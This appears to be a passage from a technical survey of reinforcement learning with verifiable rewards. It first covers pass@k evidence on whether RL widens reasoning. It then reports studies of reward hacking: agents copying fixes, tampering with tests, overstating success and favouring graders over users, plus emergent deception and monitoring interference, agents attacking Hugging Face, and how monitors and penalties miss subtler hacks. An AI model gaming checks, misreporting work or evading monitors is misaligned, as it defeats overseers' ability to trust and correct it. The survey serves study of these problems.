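Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

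1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. The usual estimator for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the sample are all failures. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible sets of four contain no success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.45. Putting p = 2/16 into the first formula gives 0.41. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero.

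Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and the trained model solves them with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the seventh. GRPO could produce this result. At a 2% success rate, most groups of eight rollouts contain no successes, so the second problem seldom contributes to an update. Meanwhile, training on other problems can make the model less likely to try the one approach that solves it.

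### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossing curves like these in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they argued that current RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already sample. The paper received a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later work responds to it.

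For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, including the DAPO model. They also tested coding models and a model that reasons about images. The trained models led at k = 1 on the mathematics benchmarks, but the base models caught up and passed them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. When they ran their own training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 kept falling.

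After training, more problems had a success rate near 100% and fewer had a rate of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. Almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved were ones the base model could also solve.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token). The perplexity was low, as it is for solutions that the base model itself tends to write. This is weaker evidence than the curves, because it covers only two problems and an average can hide a crucial step. A single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 2,000-token solution by less than 0.5%.

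The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Increasing rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Lower entropy explained only part of the loss, since the trained model still fell behind when the researchers raised its sampling temperature to make its outputs as varied as the base model's.

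Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k, which fits the idea that a teacher can supply approaches the student never samples.

### Right answers by luck

Very large values of k also reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed blindly 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. On a question with four options, 16 blind guesses have a 99% chance. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored lower than that on GPQA-Diamond in 16 attempts (91%), as did the same model after training (84%). On such a test, pass@k at large k mostly measures how much a model varies its answers.

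Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. So the base model's correct answers were not all luck, but six AIME problems are too few to show how often they were.

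In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning several times for each solution. They compared the DAPO model with its base, Qwen2.5-32B. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up when given more attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

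The judge could have favoured the trained model by rejecting sound but untidy reasoning from the base model. To test this, the researchers read cases where a model gave a few right answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning, and agreed that the errors the judge found were serious. The trained model had an advantage on only some benchmarks. On easier mathematics sets, the base model could also reason correctly given enough attempts, and on Minerva, training brought no improvement. The DAPO training problems all have whole-number answers, while many Minerva problems do not.

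Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at large k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's solutions. Yue and colleagues had seen the usual pattern with other coding models, in which the base model overtakes the trained one as k grows, so the result seems to depend on the model and the training recipe.

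### Longer runs and a little help from a teacher

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that reinforcement learning needs more time. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training widened coverage, the range of problems a model solves at least once. According to Cheng and colleagues, the gains were substantial mainly where the base model started with low coverage. Wen and colleagues add that *ProRL* also found some losses in pass@k. They also report its conjecture that the earlier results arose because those runs covered one domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had begun to explore.

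A longer run still can't learn from a problem on which every rollout fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore added a small amount of teaching at the edge of what the model could do. They repeated three steps three times:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
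2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it fails in all 256. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that suits the model's current level.

They tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 problems from MATH. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. The effects of plain GRPO varied widely. For a Llama model, it cut pass@256 on the MATH problems from 73.6 to 55.4, whereas the curriculum raised it to 88.0.

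The solutions came from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can discover new approaches on its own. It compares the full method only with plain GRPO and the base model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the 20 solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems on its first attempt, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same DeepSeek model to check solutions to AIME problems. An unsuitable prompt or a tight length limit could explain the low scores, so some of the gain may reflect only better formatting.

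### Where coverage grows and where it shrinks

The Berkeley study by Cheng and colleagues, discussed earlier, contains the most detailed comparison so far. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. They sampled 1,024 attempts at every test problem before training and after 200 steps of GRPO.

| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
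|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In five of the six mathematics comparisons, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Coverage grew for both models on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, although neither model had trained on it.

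The mathematics results are weak evidence. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two of the 30 questions. The base model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, and the trained model never solved either. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once. In a standard paired test, a change of two questions has a p-value of 0.5, so it could easily be chance.

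The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss. After training, Gemma still solved all 16 problems it had solved before, and it solved 14 new ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all 14 changes going in the same direction would be about 0.0001. Gemma's first-attempt accuracy still fell, because it gave 2,819 fewer correct responses on the 16 old problems and only 1,011 more on the new ones. Of those 1,011, 749 were on a single problem. In the example that Cheng and colleagues print, the original model's plan delivers only the red box, while the trained model's plan delivers all three boxes.

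The training data matter too. When Qwen also trained on coding problems, its pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6, higher than with mathematics alone, but its pass@1024 fell to 60.5. It solved 12 problems that the base model had not, but failed on 22 that the base model had solved. The base model had solved one of those 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the inputs first. After training, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow.

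### Fewer strategies, some of them unfamiliar

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses from Qwen before and after mathematics training, on each of 240 questions. A language model described the strategy in each response. It then grouped the descriptions without being told which version had produced each response, and a second model checked the groups. Two responses counted as the same strategy if they differed only in notation, arithmetic or completeness.

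The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two elements of a list that are at least a given distance apart. The base model used three methods, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 responses.

Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In another programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. The base model could already use binary search, as it had done elsewhere, so training affected when the model used it.

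Sixteen samples can't show that the base model never uses a strategy. A strategy that appears in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of being missing from any 16. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The count also includes failed attempts. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on new strategies, and the true figure is probably well below it.

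### How reweighting can change coverage

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model of reasoning in two stages. The policy first picks a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. The chance of solving a problem is

Σ (probability of picking strategy z) × (chance that z then gives the right answer)

summed over the strategies that can work. Training raises the probability of the strategies that succeed on the training problems. With a single training problem, the weight of a strategy on a new problem becomes

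old probability × (probability after training / probability before training)^c

where the ratio comes from the training problem and c measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal features. The new weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the base model has three strategies for a new problem, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.195 and 0.005, and only the last one works. If training on other problems removes the first strategy and keeps the ratio of the other two, the probability of the working strategy rises to 0.025, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 80%. If training removes the working strategy instead, that chance falls to zero. Coverage can therefore widen or narrow without the model learning a new strategy.

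Pass@k at large k depends mostly on problems with a per-attempt success rate near 1/k. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 90% barely changes the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, but cutting the rate from 0.1% to zero lowers that chance from 64% to zero. Average first-attempt accuracy depends mainly on problems the model solves more often, so the two measures can easily move in opposite directions.

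The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that reinforcement learning creates new ones. It does show that wider coverage, as on BoxNet, is not proof of a new strategy.

The distinction also becomes less useful for long tasks. If a task needs 20 steps in a row and the base model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises that to 95% of the time, the model completes the task in 36% of attempts. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but for anyone using it, completing the task is a new ability.

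### Transfer and forgetting

Training that changes which strategies a model prefers can help or harm its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. They also fine-tuned copies of the models on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model, to compare reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

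| Benchmark | Qwen before | After RL | After SFT | Gemma before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ToolUse (single tool calls) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
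| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on four. Supervised fine-tuning improved Qwen on four and Gemma on none. Mathematics training therefore improves some other skills, but a gain in mathematics doesn't predict which ones.

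Some of the losses come from habits that help with mathematics but with little else. In one ToolUse question, the base model requested five facts about axolotls with a single correct tool call. After reinforcement learning, it made the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Qwen also became worse at refusing harmful requests, and its score on one safety test fell from 74.0 to 66.3.

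Earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite also found that reinforcement learning transfers more widely than SFT and causes less forgetting. One reason is that the model trains on its own responses, which keeps it closer to where it started. In the two-stage theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the base model's preferences among them. SFT strengthens only the strategies in the teacher's solutions, so the result depends on how well teacher and student match. That may be why SFT on a Qwen teacher's solutions harmed Gemma more than Qwen.

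The comparison probably exaggerates the damage from SFT. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 0.0 suggests that the model stopped answering in the required form. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement learning runs, and Qwen learned far more mathematics from them. SFT also lacked the mixed data and equal budget that helped it in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*.

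The two model families also started from different points. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through post-training, while the Qwen model was a base model. Qwen therefore had more to gain from learning to finish an answer properly, and Gemma's performance had further to fall. A fair comparison of the families would start both from base models.

### What would settle the question

A decisive test needs problems that require a skill missing from the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues came close with their artificial word problems, because they controlled all the data. The test also needs either answers that can't be guessed or a check on the reasoning. It needs several hundred problems, because two questions can reverse a result on AIME.

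Whether an ability looks new after training also depends on how many attempts the original model gets. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row. Reinforcement learning can make use of successes that rare. If 10,000 training problems all call for a strategy that works once in 10,000 attempts, and each gets 16 rollouts, about 16 rollouts in total will succeed and the update can reinforce them. A test that gives the original model 1,024 attempts per problem would often miss that strategy and count it as new after training.

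Sampling settings can distort the comparison too. Both Yue and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If training raises the probability of one opening token from 90% to 96%, the model will never use the others in the test, though they still have a combined probability of 4%. This makes a sharpened model look narrower than it is, so a decisive test should also sample without the cutoff.

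The published runs are small compared with commercial ones. They mostly use models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and problems that a model answers in a single response. The Berkeley runs took roughly 4,000 GPU-hours to reach step 200, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues suggest that poor exploration and the lack of interaction with an environment may explain their results, and agent training supplies that interaction. Outsiders can't draw the same curves for closed frontier systems because they can't sample from the base models.

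## Reward hacking: high scores without the intended work

A verifier measures something simpler than what the developer wants. For the calendar bug, the developer wants a function that counts days correctly, but the verifier only checks whether the code passes 142 tests. An agent can pass them without working out the repair, for instance by finding a copy of the original fix or tampering with the tests. A verifier error does limited damage if no model exploits it. Reward hacking begins when the policy finds a way to exploit an error and training reinforces that behavior.

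### How a shortcut spreads

The update makes a rewarded shortcut more likely, just as it does any other success. Suppose a model genuinely attempts a repair 98% of the time and takes a shortcut the other 2%. Genuine attempts pass the tests 30% of the time, and shortcuts pass 90% of the time. Expert iteration repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its passing attempts. Because shortcuts pass three times as often as genuine attempts, the odds of a shortcut triple in each round.

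| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Genuine repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | 6% | 33% | 28% |
| 2 | 16% | 39% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 51% | 19% |
| 4 | 62% | 67% | 11% |

The score more than doubles while the number of genuine repairs falls by more than half. The example holds the success rate of genuine attempts at 30%, but real training would also raise it. If genuine attempts passed as often as the shortcut, the shortcut would stop spreading. Hard tasks are therefore the most vulnerable, as Lyu and colleagues found when they trained a policy against model judges.

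Other kinds of training can have the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a model trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognise which hospitals had more cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The review comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of more powerful AI.

### Copied repairs in Alibaba's training runs

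While the Qwen Team was training the software specialist for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent increasingly fetched the original fixes over the internet instead of writing its own. It learned to do this even though the team had removed later commits and links to the online copy from each repository. The team couldn't cut off internet access because agents also need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it added a rule to block any tool call that contains both a link to a code repository and a network command, and to tell the agent what was blocked.

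The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* plots SWE-bench Verified scores during training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers, so those scores count both copied and genuine repairs and can't measure programming skill. The team read a selection of rollouts from training with the blocker and concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped. The report doesn't say how many rollouts the team read or how often it found hacking before and after.

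The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports rates of reward hacking. The team first had an automated reviewer look for suspicious behaviour in rollouts from Qwen-Turbo. The environments already had protections, such as cleaned repository histories and no internet access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
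| Retrieving solution files | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix outside the environment | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The Qwen Team infers that its protections had removed most of the benefit of tampering and searching the history, while retrieving solutions still helped. This is plausible, but an agent may also tamper when it can't fix the bug. The lower pass rates could then reflect harder tasks, which the table doesn't separate from easier ones.

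The team next trained another version of Qwen-Turbo with a behaviour monitor. The monitor checks each rollout's commands, network use and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and training penalises the tokens involved in a match. After each stretch of training, an agent reviews new rollouts for tricks missing from the list, and the team adds those that recur.

The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. "Clean" passes are those the monitor did not flag, and the last column gives the total of clean and flagged passes.

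| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

On average, flagged passes fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%. The ordinary benchmark score also fell by about eight points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the model that cheated more. In the run without a monitor, the clean score dropped sharply late in training, even though the overall pass rate could stay high.

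The 0.56% is the rate of hacking detected by the same monitor that the model was penalised for triggering during training. If the model had learned a trick that the monitor missed, solutions using it would appear in the table as clean passes. The monitor may also have flagged some genuine repairs, which would make the unmonitored model look worse than it was. An independent audit of the clean passes would show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

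### The case against a fixed reward

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. People can't write down everything they want from a piece of software, and often notice an omission only when they see the result. Training widens the gap between the written check and what they intended, because it favours whatever scores well. Eventually the policy exploits the verifier's errors, or passes nearly everything, which leaves too little difference in reward to learn from. The developer then improves the verifier, until the new version fails in the same ways.

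The paper argues that each existing type of verifier lacks one of the qualities it needs. Unit tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what people want. Model judges are also cheap to run and can check more, but they are easier to exploit. Human experts are reliable but too slow for training.

For example, a policy trained to design websites learned to write ever longer code when model judges scored its source code and screenshots. The team replaced these judges with a system that clicks through the page in a real browser and has a model judge the recorded behaviour. Test scores were higher and code length stayed stable.

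The claim is too broad. Lean's kernel remains a sound check on proofs however capable the policy becomes, provided the formal statement is right. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular behaviour. The theorem doesn't prevent a developer from verifying one specific program, and it applies equally to code from weak and strong models.

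The claim is more convincing for ordinary software, where nobody has a complete formal statement of the goal. Even there, the evidence comes from a few types of task at one company. The team kept updating its monitor's list of patterns, but its main results don't compare this with using a fixed list, which would be the most direct test.

### Cheating in evaluations

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has found reward hacking in models that had finished training. Models earn no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so METR interprets the cheating as a habit learned in training and carried over to similar tasks.

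METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3, which hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the agent.

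Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all reward hacking. METR showed o3 a plan to cheat that o3 itself had produced and asked whether the plan matched what the user wanted. o3 answered no all ten times. METR has also paid people to do these tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one case in which a person cheated in a similar way.

The true rates may be higher. METR compared two ways of finding hacks in runs from an earlier Anthropic model: reading unusually high-scoring runs and having a model review the transcripts. Together the two methods found five cases, but only two of the five were found by both.

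Later models have had much higher rates of reward hacking on some tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode in about 80% of attempts. This figure can't be compared directly with o3's 0.7%, because the tasks were different and o3's own rate varied enormously between test suites.

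Cheating can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

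| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task properly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

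Public coding benchmarks have a similar problem, since the original fixes are often online. The coding software company Cursor had a model review 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the reviewing model judged 63% of the successful rollouts to have retrieved a known solution. If a model scored 60% with that rate of retrieval, it would have solved only about 22% of the tasks itself. However, the audit relies on a model's judgment, and Claude might have been able to write some of the retrieved fixes itself.

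Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, from May 2026, tests agents that use tools. According to Rogero's summary, hacking was widespread but took different forms in different models, and reinforcement learning was associated with higher rates. Some models that didn't hack on the standard tasks did on harder versions. In 72% of the hacking cases, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its reasoning, often as a legitimate solution.

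### Whether stronger models hack more

Published comparisons differ on whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero's review, Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that measures how readily models exploit test cases, found the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which covers long coding tasks, found less hacking in stronger models. Barber and Denain wrote in January 2026 that models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year, although their interviewees still named resistance to hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

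These findings could all be correct. A stronger model can find more shortcuts, but it can also complete more tasks without one. When all models face the same tasks, the stronger ones may hack less because they need shortcuts less often, though they may hack more on tasks that none of the models can do. Developers also train against hacking to different degrees, which could explain why the exceptions cluster by company. A fair comparison would measure hacking rates at equal difficulty for each model, for example on tasks that it solves properly 20% of the time.

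There is more agreement that reward hacking methods are becoming more elaborate. Rogero describes agents that looked for another route when one was blocked, and Anthropic found eighteen attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to BrowseComp, two of which succeeded.

### Effects on other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on code also becomes less trustworthy in general. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses for its own models.

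The model learned to hack, and other bad behaviour increased sharply at the same time. Rogero lists deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so chat-only tests would have missed it. The researchers gave the model information on how to cheat, so the experiment shows what can follow once a model learns to hack, but is weaker evidence of how often a model would start hacking by itself.

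They then told the model in its training instructions that taking the shortcut was acceptable, which reduced the broader misbehaviour. One explanation is that taking a shortcut against the user's wishes trains the model to disobey, while taking a permitted one is still following instructions. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works. Later research found that common remedies of this type can leave behind bad behaviour that reappears when a prompt contains certain cues.

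In another experiment, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether models favour the grader over the user. They fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then created conflicts between those preferences. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. One would expect this from training that rewards whatever the grader accepts.

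Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. It rated the behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of the sessions. The sessions don't show whether reward hacking in training caused the behaviour.

### The July 2026 incident and the pauses

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills, according to the Washington Examiner (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheats (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

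In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access.

### How well the remedies work

Hiding the tests and the scoring code from the agent appears to reduce reward hacking. o3 hacked much more often on tasks where the scorer was visible, although those tasks differed in other ways too. Hiding them is not a complete defence, since in one METR task GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests.

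Developers can also run the verifier where the agent can't change it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, each verifier runs in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files. Most verifiers also retest earlier features. For tasks that ask for faster code, the reward is

reward = c × v

where c is 1 if the output is correct and v is 1 if the code beats a reference solution's speed-up, and each is otherwise 0. Fast but wrong code therefore earns nothing. This is a sensible design, but the benchmark's description of it doesn't measure how much hacking it prevents. Isolation also protects only the scoring program. Qwen3-Coder-Next's verifiers ran in separate containers too, and without the blocker its agent still learned to copy repairs.

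Audits of rollouts uncover tricks that nobody anticipated but require a lot of reading. Suppose 0.7% of rollouts contain a hack, and a model reviewer catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 rollouts, it flags 56 that contain hacks and about 500 that don't, so a person checking the flagged rollouts finds a hack in only about one in ten. METR reports very high false-positive rates for both of its methods and uses the methods only to choose which runs people should read.

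The model's written reasoning can make audits more accurate. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 requests that METR had sent to o3. METR read the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that they contained reasoning about hacking. This is good evidence that the classifier is right about the clearest cases, but it doesn't show how many others it missed.

When an audit finds a loophole, METR recommends fixing the scoring function instead of punishing the model. But a fix can't reverse what the model has already learned. According to Rogero, OpenAI's agents exploited an internal software system for more than two months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI removed their access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting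 harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Telling a trained model not to cheat has had little effect. On one task, METR ran o3 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with each of four additions. The model planned to hack in 80% of the original runs and in 70% to 95% of the others. The rate was highest when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended, but with so few runs these differences could be chance. There is better evidence, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, that permitting shortcuts during training can limit the spread of cheating to other behaviour. The model still takes the shortcuts, so a developer who wants genuine repairs needs a sound verifier.

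Penalties have the largest measured effect, reported in *The Verification Horizon*, but what they achieved is also the most uncertain. A penalty discourages the hacks a monitor detects but leaves the reward for any it misses, so the model may learn subtler ones. METR therefore says that if blatant hacking disappeared, it would need to check more carefully whether developers had solved the problem. Penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning also risks teaching it to keep hacking but leave out the evidence, which is why METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to penalise GPT-5.6 Sol in this way.
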